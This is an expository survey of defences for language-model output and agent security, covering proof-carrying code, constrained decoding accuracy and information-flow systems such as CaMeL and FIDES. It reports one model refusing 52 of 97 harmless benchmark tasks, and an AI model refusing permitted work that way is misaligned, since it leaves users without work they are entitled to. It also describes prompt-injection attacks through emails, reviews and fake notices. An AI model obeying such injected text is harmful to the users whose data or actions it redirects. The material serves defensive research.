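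The argument also applies to language models because another program often reads their output. Simple formats make it easier to ensure that the filter and the receiving program interpret a message in the same way. But a valid request can still be harmful, such as one to delete a mailbox.

### Asking for a proof

Another approach keeps the more powerful language but requires the supplier of a program to prove that it is safe. George Necula proposed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. The recipient sets a safety policy, and software derives a formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier sends a proof of the formula, and a small checker checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

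Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick. A filter therefore wouldn't need a built-in proof of the Riemann hypothesis to accept the program that deletes the user's files only if the hypothesis is false. Anyone who wanted the program accepted could attach a machine-checkable proof. A small filter could also check a proof that only a much larger model could have found. The filter would still be one-sided, because it would block every harmless program whose supplier can't find a proof.

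Cai and colleagues describe how researchers have added this method to eBPF. When the verifier cannot show that a step is safe, it produces a formula that can be true only if the program can reach the step and break the rule. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true, and a checker inside the kernel examines the proof. For the program with the two records, the proof is 33 steps long and 852 bytes in size. With such proofs, the kernel has accepted thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

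Safety then depends on the checker being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. It accepted the supplier's conclusion for some proof steps without checking it, and the researchers showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it is correct, rejects the forged proofs and runs 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the verifier to produce the right formula and on the compiler to translate Keel's code correctly.

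### Language models that write proofs

Writing proofs used to take so much expert labour that few programs had them. Language models can now write a program and its proof together. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task that starts from a formal specification, made up of a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that relates the inputs to the results. The model succeeds if a verifier accepts its proof that the program stops and meets the postcondition for every allowed input.

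Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested models on 12,504 specifications. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny and Verus a solver does much of the proving, while in Lean the model has to write out the proof. On a separate verification-only task in Dafny, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Li and colleagues have since had the model plan the program and the proof together, which raised success rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two standard methods.

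AI agents can also do this on a much larger scale. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a project in which agents wrote 1,266,274 lines in 102 days to verify xv6, a small operating system. People don't have to trust most of those lines, because a proof checker examines them, but the statement of the final theorem has to be right.

Getting that statement right is now a large part of the difficulty. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would stop. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The earlier method's prompt did not ask for postconditions, so these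 figures are better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of what models can do. But even with a method that required postconditions to refer to the specification, 11% to 15% of verified programs failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

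Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, separated the two tasks by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues. The model resolved 85.0% of them unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specifications, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of them passed an audit. The faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

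### What the restrictions cost

The loss of expressive power is clearest in eBPF and Cedar, where some programs have to be rewritten and others cannot be written at all. A provider that allowed only such languages would have to refuse most requests for code. It would also have to remove or check comments and quoted text, because this free text could contain a program in any other language.

Proofs allow more powerful languages but require writing and maintaining specifications. *BODHI* (2026) cites a change to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the specification and proofs took about one person-year. Models may reduce this work, although the best of 12 models in an earlier test wrote only 55.10% of kernel specifications correctly.

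A provider's filter may be able to check every program against one short policy, such as "write only to this folder and never use the network", instead of a full specification of each program. Experts can spend a long time getting that one policy right. The provider has to write it, since a malicious user would choose one that permits the harm they intend.

However, a proof covers only what the policy or specification mentions. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system produced verified solutions to 52 programming problems of medium difficulty. Only 6 passed when run on tests, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. Proving that a program gives the right result doesn't limit how long it takes. Likewise, an eBPF program can satisfy every rule about memory and termination and still discard all of a company's network traffic.

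Some harms are hard to write into a specification. A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may both encrypt every file in a folder, and a policy that allows one will allow the other. They differ in whether the owner agreed and who holds the key, and neither fact has to appear in the program.

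## How much ability does a model lose under a fixed format?

A model restricted to a fixed format or a checkable language can't give some answers. It may also get more of the remaining answers wrong, because keeping to a format could interfere with working out what to say. Researchers have been measuring this possible loss of accuracy since 2024 and still disagree about its size and cause.

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues. They found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason inside a JSON record instead of in ordinary prose. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most follow-up studies blamed constrained decoding, which masks (removes) the tokens that would break the format. But a developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and turns on masking at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

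### The proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and would write the right answer, a sequence of T tokens called Y*, with probability P(Y*) if nothing were masked. Masking divides this by the product of the Z values along the answer's path, as explained earlier, so the probability becomes

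P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it never lowers a probability. In the earlier email assistant example, masking raised the probability of "invoice reminder" from 0.02 to 0.25. That was a larger share than it should have had, but a user who has received an invoice reminder is still more likely to see the right notice than without masking.

The proof requires the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning to be the same with and without masking, and the permitted set to contain the right answer. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, since the receiving software couldn't read it.

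The experiments used ten open models to solve problems and an eleventh to extract answers in one of the set-ups. The tasks included school maths (the GSM8K test), competition maths, and joining the last letters of several names. With matched prompts and formats, masking maintained or improved accuracy.

Some of the gains came from making answers readable by software. Gemma2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% with masking. Without masking, software could parse only 0.2% of its outputs, because the scoring rejected even correct JSON if the model put code-block markers around it. Other gains came from restricting the answer's content. In the letters task, requiring exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. One output listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but gave the answer as "oya", and the mask restored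 the missing letter.

Dang and Ermon found a similar benefit in diffusion models. When they switched one model from always choosing the most likely token to random sampling, its accuracy on JSON function calls fell from 63.9% to 22.3%, and constrained decoding recovered most of the loss.

However, a format can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even if masking does not. Llama3-8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned in free text and then wrote a masked answer. When it had to reason inside the JSON record, it scored 2.0% with masking and 0% without. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to what the prompt asks the model to do.

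### Measurements that point to the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also attribute most of the loss to the prompt. They gave six open models identical prompts with and without masking. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano did badly when masking enforced formats other than JSON, and lost 59.4 points on maths problems in XML.

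Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion from 200 GSM8K problems, with the task and schema held fixed:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Points lost to masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 |

The gpt-oss-20b result is noisier than the others. Two of the three models were more accurate with enforced JSON than in free text, so the alarming figure comes from one model. These experiments are also easy to get wrong. In a first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because Verma had left its thinking mode on and it reached the token limit before answering.

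In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) report larger losses across six models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.4% to 71.2% when asked for JSON, and to 43.6% with masking.

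In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

### What counts as a right answer

Much of this conflict comes from how the studies score answers. The no-loss argument also applies to a whole record that includes reasoning. Masking can't lower the probability of any output that is both right and in the allowed format. If a score falls when only the mask changes, that score must count right answers that the mask forbids, such as a correct number in ordinary prose.

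The results of Reddy and colleagues largely fit this explanation. The 71.2% for their 7-billion-parameter model includes right answers in any format. When they counted only answers that were both right and valid JSON, prompting alone gave 40.4%, less than the 43.6% with masking. On MATH500, masking did at least as well as prompting by this stricter measure for five of the six models, and was 0.4 points behind for the sixth.

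On GSM8K, however, the largest model tested scored 91.1% with prompting and 86.4% with masking, which suggests that something besides the mask differed. On a set of symbolic problems, masking did worse for four of the six models, but the published prompt specifies different brackets around the answer than the grammar requires.

Strict scoring also removes most of the loss in Ray's main test. The share of answers that were both right and valid was 12.0% with prompting and 11.0% with the enforced schema.

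Another of Ray's results is harder to explain. A small model turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and all its outputs were valid JSON with or without masking. Yet only 48.0% of the entries were correct with masking, compared with 91.5% without it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. If the unmasked outputs were already valid, a mask that allowed them should have changed nothing. Either the mask excluded outputs that the checker accepted, perhaps because their fields were in a different order, or the two runs differed in some other way.

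Verma's test of function calls matched the proof's prediction. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. Masking itself therefore does not explain the 25.3-point loss on GSM8K. If the mask was the only change, at least a quarter of Llama's outputs must have been correct answers in a form that the grammar excluded.

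Prompts that don't match the mask can also produce large losses. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, found that Qwen 2.5-7B gave correct and valid answers to 74.3% of GSM8K problems when told to write JSON. With masking but no instructions about the format, the rate was 32.8%. Lee and colleagues left out this combination because it produces incoherent text.

The studies are therefore mostly compatible. If a provider's filter would block every badly formatted output anyway, masking should be at least as accurate as blocking, provided the prompt and the mask match. The loss from requiring the format at all is separate, and ranges from none to almost all of a model's ability on a task. The results for newer commercial models suggest that this loss can disappear, but the studies cover mostly small models and simple formats, so a provider would have to test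 its own model and format.

Masking also makes errors harder to notice. In Ray's main test, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Software can reject a malformed record and try again, but if a valid record has the wrong duration, it will book the meeting anyway.

### Why a model needs room to work

Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format that has room only for the answer. The masked model answered 27, the value of the intermediate expression 2x − 1. After working through the problem in free text, it gave the correct answer, 14.

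Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. This limits how many successive steps of computation they can do for each token. A model can get around this limit by writing out its working, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A format that allows only "yes" or "no" leaves no tokens for working.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a format allows only a finite set of answers, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of moderate size can solve without needing more layers as the input grows.

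Most theorists believe that deciding whether a route exists from one place to another on a map of one-way streets is a problem outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can answer correctly for every map when it may output only "yes" or "no". A suitable transformer can solve the problem if it may write out its working, because it can then simulate any ordinary computer program, using about one token per step.

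The theorem concerns maps of unlimited size, so a large model might still answer every question about a small map immediately. It also doesn't predict how many points a model will lose on a benchmark. It is compatible with the no-loss proof of Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a remedy, a grammar that allows free text for the reasoning and then requires an answer in the fixed format. They prove that this restores the lost problem-solving power in principle. In their experiments, a system that switched between free and masked writing was up to 10 points more accurate than the alternatives.

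### Drafting before formatting

Reddy and colleagues separate the two stages completely. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then reads it in a second pass and writes the formatted answer with masking. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.24% to 39.04%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.43% to 95.15%. The draft contains the working and also makes the required format more likely, so masking removes less probability and distorts the output less.

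Drafting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On MATH500, 76.0% of the largest model's drafts were right, but only 58.6% of its final answers were, compared with 47.6% for masking without a draft. In the four models for which the paper reports these figures, the second pass preserved between 73% and 84% of the right answers and corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong ones.

A draft, like Claude's thinking, is free text, and the exact check covers only the answer. The provider therefore has to filter the draft separately or delete it. If the draft is deleted, an answer from a short list gives the user only a few bits, however long the draft was, but the user can't check the reasoning.

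Private reasoning can also make a short answer more dangerous. A "yes" to whether a weapon design would work is far more useful to someone who wants to build the weapon if it is based on pages of calculation than if it is a guess. People who vet a list of answers should therefore assume that the model may choose among them very well.

### How much slower are the answers?

Estimates of the delay from masking vary widely. Verma found that recent software took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long to generate each token with a JSON constraint. Galeone and colleagues found that answers took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long, but their baseline was a model with no instructions about format. They also work for a company that developed the prompt-writing system they recommend instead of masking.

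The measures also differ. Time per answer includes any extra tokens a model writes because of the format, while tokens per second leaves them out. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, masking made a whole run of MATH500 take 2.4 to 10.6 times as long, and drafting added another 13% to 46%. A method with less overhead lets the model reason freely, then turns on masking within the same response. Nguyen and colleagues found that this switch added fewer than 15 tokens.

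### Accuracy and range

The no-loss proof's main assumption is that the permitted set contains the right answer, and a safety allowlist may not satisfy it. If the right answer is missing from the set, the model has zero probability of giving it, however well it has reasoned. This happened to the email assistant that had to report a wedding invitation as a meeting or an invoice.

A model loses range when its list of allowed answers omits the right answer to some requests, and it loses accuracy when it makes more mistakes on the requests it can still answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 800 out of 1,000 requests correctly in free text, and is then restricted to a list that contains the right answer to 600 of the 1,000. Even if its accuracy on those 600 rises to 90%, it gives only 540 right answers. Drafting and better prompts could raise that to 600 at most.

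For the other 400 requests, a "none of these" option helps only if the model uses it. In Verma's tests with requests that no available function suited, Qwen3-8B called none 91.5% of the time, but Mistral-7B did so only 46.0% of the time.

A model can often convey a meaning even when particular words are banned. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask banned both words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, but the best model still conveyed the correct verdict 85.8% of the time. They consider this promising for content filtering, since the model remains useful without the banned words. However, the filter would fail if its purpose were to keep the verdict from the user.

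A safety filter is meant to limit what a model can say, but the same restriction also removes harmless answers. These accuracy tests mostly don't measure that loss, because their formats can nearly always express the right answer.

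## Can permissions on actions take the place of judging text?

The code of a backup tool may look like that of ransomware, but the system that runs the program can record who asked for what, so it may be able to determine whether the owner of the files agreed. Many language models now work as agents, which act through tools such as functions that search a mailbox, fetch a file or send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which is a short record with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then carries out the call or refuses it.

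When a model calls a tool, software can check which tool it is, what the arguments are and where the data in them came from. Each check compares short strings or small sets, so it is decidable and quick, and it doesn't depend on what any text means. For example, an email assistant might have permission to send mail only to the user's 200 contacts. The software then compares the recipient with those 200 addresses and can ignore the body of the message.

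### Who caused the action

A list of permitted actions is not enough, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who caused it. A user may want the assistant to delete a folder of old mail, but a stranger shouldn't be able to cause the deletion through a prompt injection, such as an email that tells the assistant to delete the folder.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection, traces the problem to how models receive text. The user's request and the text of an email, for example, reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of the sequence and ignore those in another.

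The surrounding software can keep the two apart by attaching information to data. A provenance label records the source of a piece of data, such as the user or an unknown sender. A capability, in the security sense, is a token attached to a component or a piece of data that specifies its permitted uses, such as who may read a file. When the software computes a new value from older ones, the new value inherits their labels and restrictions.

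### Levels of trust

Glukhov and colleagues set out rules of this kind in an appendix to their paper on the limits of filtering. They give every user, model, tool and file a level of trust, and adapt the Biba model, a set of rules from 1977 for protecting data from corruption:

- A tool carries out instructions only from users and models at its own level or higher.
- Users, models and tools read data only from their own level or higher.
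- They change or create files only at their own level or lower.

Low-trust sources therefore cannot instruct or alter high-trust ones, and enforcing this does not require anyone to judge what any information means. It holds for any sequence of actions, because no permitted action moves information from a lower trust level to a higher one.

Applied strictly, the rules would make the email assistant useless. If strangers' emails have a low level and the assistant has the user's level, it can't read the emails. If the assistant has the emails' level, it can read them but can't change the user's calendar.

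Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the rules alone are too restrictive, so they use filters to make exceptions. For example, the assistant could turn a stranger's email into one of the approved templates described earlier, and the template could then move up to the calendar software. The filter has to check only a few crossing points, so it can be strict there. Later designs differ mainly in what they allow to cross.

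### Two models, only one of which reads the email

Willison had proposed a simple design two years earlier, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

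Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches it, and the controller stores the email as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller display VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't cause any mail to be deleted, because the only model that reads it has no tools.

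Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the model's answer is in the set and pass it to the privileged model.

The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. The privileged model may correctly choose to send a file to the address in an email, while text in that email causes the quarantined model to supply the wrong address. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to correct it.

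### One request in CaMeL

Suppose the user writes, "Send the budget to the address in Dana's last email." CaMeL handles the request in four stages:

1. **Plan.** The privileged model reads only the request, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. **Quarantined reading.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
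3. **Labels.** The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and so from an outside source. The budget carries a capability that lists the people who may read it.
4. **Policy check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter checks whether the recipient may read the budget. If so, it sends the file. If it doesn't recognise the address, it can ask the user to approve the message.

In simplified form, the program might be:

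```
email = get_last_email(sender="Dana Ruiz")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which address should the budget go to?",
    email, type=EmailAddress)
file = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

If the email contains a prompt injection, the quarantined model may return a stranger's address. The program still has the same four steps, none of which deletes mail or fetches another file. CaMeL doesn't have to detect the injection to stop the message, because its policy check finds that the stranger isn't on the budget's list of readers. The plain dual-model pattern has no such check and would send the file.

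Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack) and a collection of prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. However, *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded against it. The rival completed 59 tasks and let a few attacks succeed. The *SecureClaw* test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

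The result also depends on whether the policy checks are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. With the checks off, CaMeL still fixes the plan in advance, but it no longer stops the budget from going to the wrong address.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels miss some indirect ways secret data can influence a result. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its labels account for every influence except those on whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language, with its checks always on, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts.

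### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't require a complete plan in advance. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

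The software uses the labels to enforce two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. A message can go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular tools, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body of the message.

The planning model sees the results of its calls as it works, but the software replaces the untrusted parts with the names of variables. If the model opens one of these variables, the software treats all the model's later decisions as untrusted, and the first policy blocks any further consequential action.

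This would prevent the assistant from carrying out a request such as "If any of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar." To allow such tasks, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer "yes" or "no", and use constrained decoding to enforce the format. The answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time into a variable, which the software passes to the calendar without showing it to the planning model. A malicious sender can cause a false calendar entry, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

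Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature. They counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent and none on FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed only 50% of ordinary tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with about 84% for the undefended agent. When the policies were applied to the ordinary agent, without hiding anything in variables, it completed 42%. Hiding untrusted data therefore recovered some of the loss, 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

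These figures may still understate how many tasks would be blocked in practice. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Real developers don't know where an attack will come from, so they would have to mark more data as untrusted, which would block more tasks.

The secrecy label prevents the agent from copying secret data into a public message, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about that data from its choices. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this, because doing so would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

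### Messages too small for an instruction

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested passing on only short, typed answers. Their quarantined agent can send the privileged agent numbers, yes-or-no answers, choices from a fixed list, or short collections of these, but not free text.

In the first case, an agent shops online and has to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined agent reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible messages, so the privileged agent receives at most log2(121) ≈ 6.9 bits from each review, however long it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score across the reviews.

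The second agent arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined part turns the other person's email into a list of one-hour slots. The third agent fixes software bugs, and its quarantined part reads the bug report and passes on a bug type chosen from a list and the numbers of the files and lines that look suspicious.

| Task | Success without defence | Success with typed messages | Attacks that succeed without defence | Attacks that succeed with typed messages |
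|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lose nothing, because a few scores or time slots contain all the information they need. The bug-fixing agent loses about a third of its successes, because people usually explain a bug in words, and a file number and a line number leave out most of the explanation.

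Each test used one fixed injection, so the zeros are weak evidence on their own. The stronger argument is that the privileged agent never reads the attacker's words, which depends on keeping the messages small. A whole number of unlimited length can encode any text, although Jacob and colleagues say that a whole number cannot represent an instruction. The review scores are safe because each has only eleven possible values. If the format cannot set a maximum for a number, the developer should list the eleven values or check the range afterwards.

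### Systems of several agents

Developers increasingly divide work between agents, with an orchestrator instructing specialised agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. An orchestrator might get a summary from a database agent and include it in its instructions to an email agent. The provenance label is lost between the two agents, and the email agent treats the instructions as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads text that a stranger may have written.

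They prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include what they read in their instructions to each other.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects instructions that depend on any tool's output. The data travels in variables that keep their labels.

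Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks each system completed.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without defence | Tasks completed without defence | With separate CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
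|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defence, so for this model the benchmark measures only the drawbacks of multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL might still protect the model from attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.

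Multi-CaMeL lowers the scores of the strongest models much less. GPT-5.5's score fell by 20.6 points, compared with 53.7 for GPT-4.1. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it misclassified the benchmark as an attack. On the other 45, Multi-CaMeL reduced its score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

However, the researchers ran every version of CaMeL without policies. Their figures therefore include the loss from fixing the plan in advance but not the further loss from checking where data goes, which was large in Garby and colleagues' banking tests.

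### Can a permission leak?

Checking one call is easy, but a series of permitted actions might give someone a right they shouldn't have. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in 1976. They described a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it can act on. Each cell lists rights, such as read, write or own. The system has a fixed set of commands for changing the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

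A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses commands to make the table simulate a Turing machine. Each row represents a square of the machine's tape, and the rights in the row represent the symbol on that square. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. A final command grants the given right only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could always detect leaks would solve the halting problem.

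The question is decidable if no command can create users, programs or files, because the table then has a finite number of possible states and an algorithm can search them all. The search may still be infeasible, since 10 programs, 20 files and 3 rights allow 2^600 different tables. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change. Few practical systems meet this condition, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes.

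Like Rice's theorem, the result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Under the rules of Glukhov and colleagues, models can create new files and tools, but nobody can change an existing level of trust, and nothing new can have a higher level than its creator. One therefore only needs to check that each kind of step is safe. The proof by Garby and colleagues likewise covers every program in their language.

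A system is harder to analyse if agents can create other agents and give them permissions, especially if developers keep adding rules. A provider that wants a guarantee should decide in advance how permissions can change. It can write the rules for individual requests in an analysable language such as Cedar.

### What developers and users give up

The main loss is in tasks where the right action depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this category, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks involve following instructions in a file, such as the details of a payment. A user may want this, but the policy can't distinguish it from a prompt injection, so FIDES blocks it.

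A fixed plan causes similar problems even without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures on ordinary tasks occurred because the model had produced its plan before seeing the data. An undefended agent can add a step when the data shows that one is needed, but CaMeL can take that step only if the plan already allows for it.

Someone also has to write the policies, which means deciding which sources to trust, who may read each file and which actions are consequential. Labels based on the source are crude, since a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies. Willison is nervous about this, and says that after two decades working on application security he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing cloud permissions.

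Running the checks can add a lot of computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Compared with an undefended agent, a version of CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens, and a version of FIDES used about 30 times as many. The FIDES version used so many because it gave the planning model the whole history again at every step.

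When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. This allows some useful tasks that the policy would otherwise block, but Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He later gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Neither the prediction nor the example shows how often people would approve a harmful action. Still, an approval prompt leaves the user to make the judgement that the policy could not, perhaps with only an unfamiliar address to judge by.

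### Misleading data and willing users

Permissions do not stop an agent from acting on false information. A seller can write fake reviews that the quarantined agent, working as intended, scores as 10, and the privileged agent may then buy a bad product. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and regard such deception as separate from prompt injection because the agent is still doing its user's task.

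False information can also affect which branch of its plan an agent follows. An agent's plan for using a website might include one set of steps if a cookie notice appears and another if it doesn't, so a fake notice can influence what the agent does without adding a step to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which fixes in advance which websites and tools each branch may use. This limits the damage if the agent follows the wrong branch, but does not ensure that it follows the right one.

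*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes an attempt to use additional models to recognise fake notices. A narrow check missed other kinds of attack, and a broader one interfered with ordinary tasks.

Permissions give even less protection when the user wants the harmful output. The designs of Willison, Debenedetti and Costa all trust the user and are meant to keep strangers from misusing the user's agent. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as an inconsequential action. If a user asks for working malware, the plan may have only one step, displaying the text. Both FIDES policies allow that step because no untrusted data has influenced it and it sends no secret to the wrong person.

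A provider can deny an agent permission to run malware it has written, but the user can copy the text and run it on another computer. To prevent that, the provider has to judge the text itself or limit who can receive it.

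## What is gained by refusing to write text the filter cannot read?

A provider that has to judge the text itself needs a filter that can read it. One way to ensure this is to let the model write only text the filter can interpret. The model then refuses to answer in a cipher, an unusual encoding or a code the user has invented, whether or not the content is harmful.

Let D be the filter's method for turning an output into plain text. The filter passes an output x only if D works on x and D(x) is in the permitted set. The filter is one-sided because it also blocks any harmless text that D can't handle. How much it blocks depends on how many formats and languages D covers.

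### A partial answer to the encoding theorem

The encoding theorem of Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the model will apply any encoding the user describes. If the model refuses to apply such encodings, any harmless sentence it writes is an ordinary answer, not an encoded message, so the filter can judge the sentence by its literal meaning.

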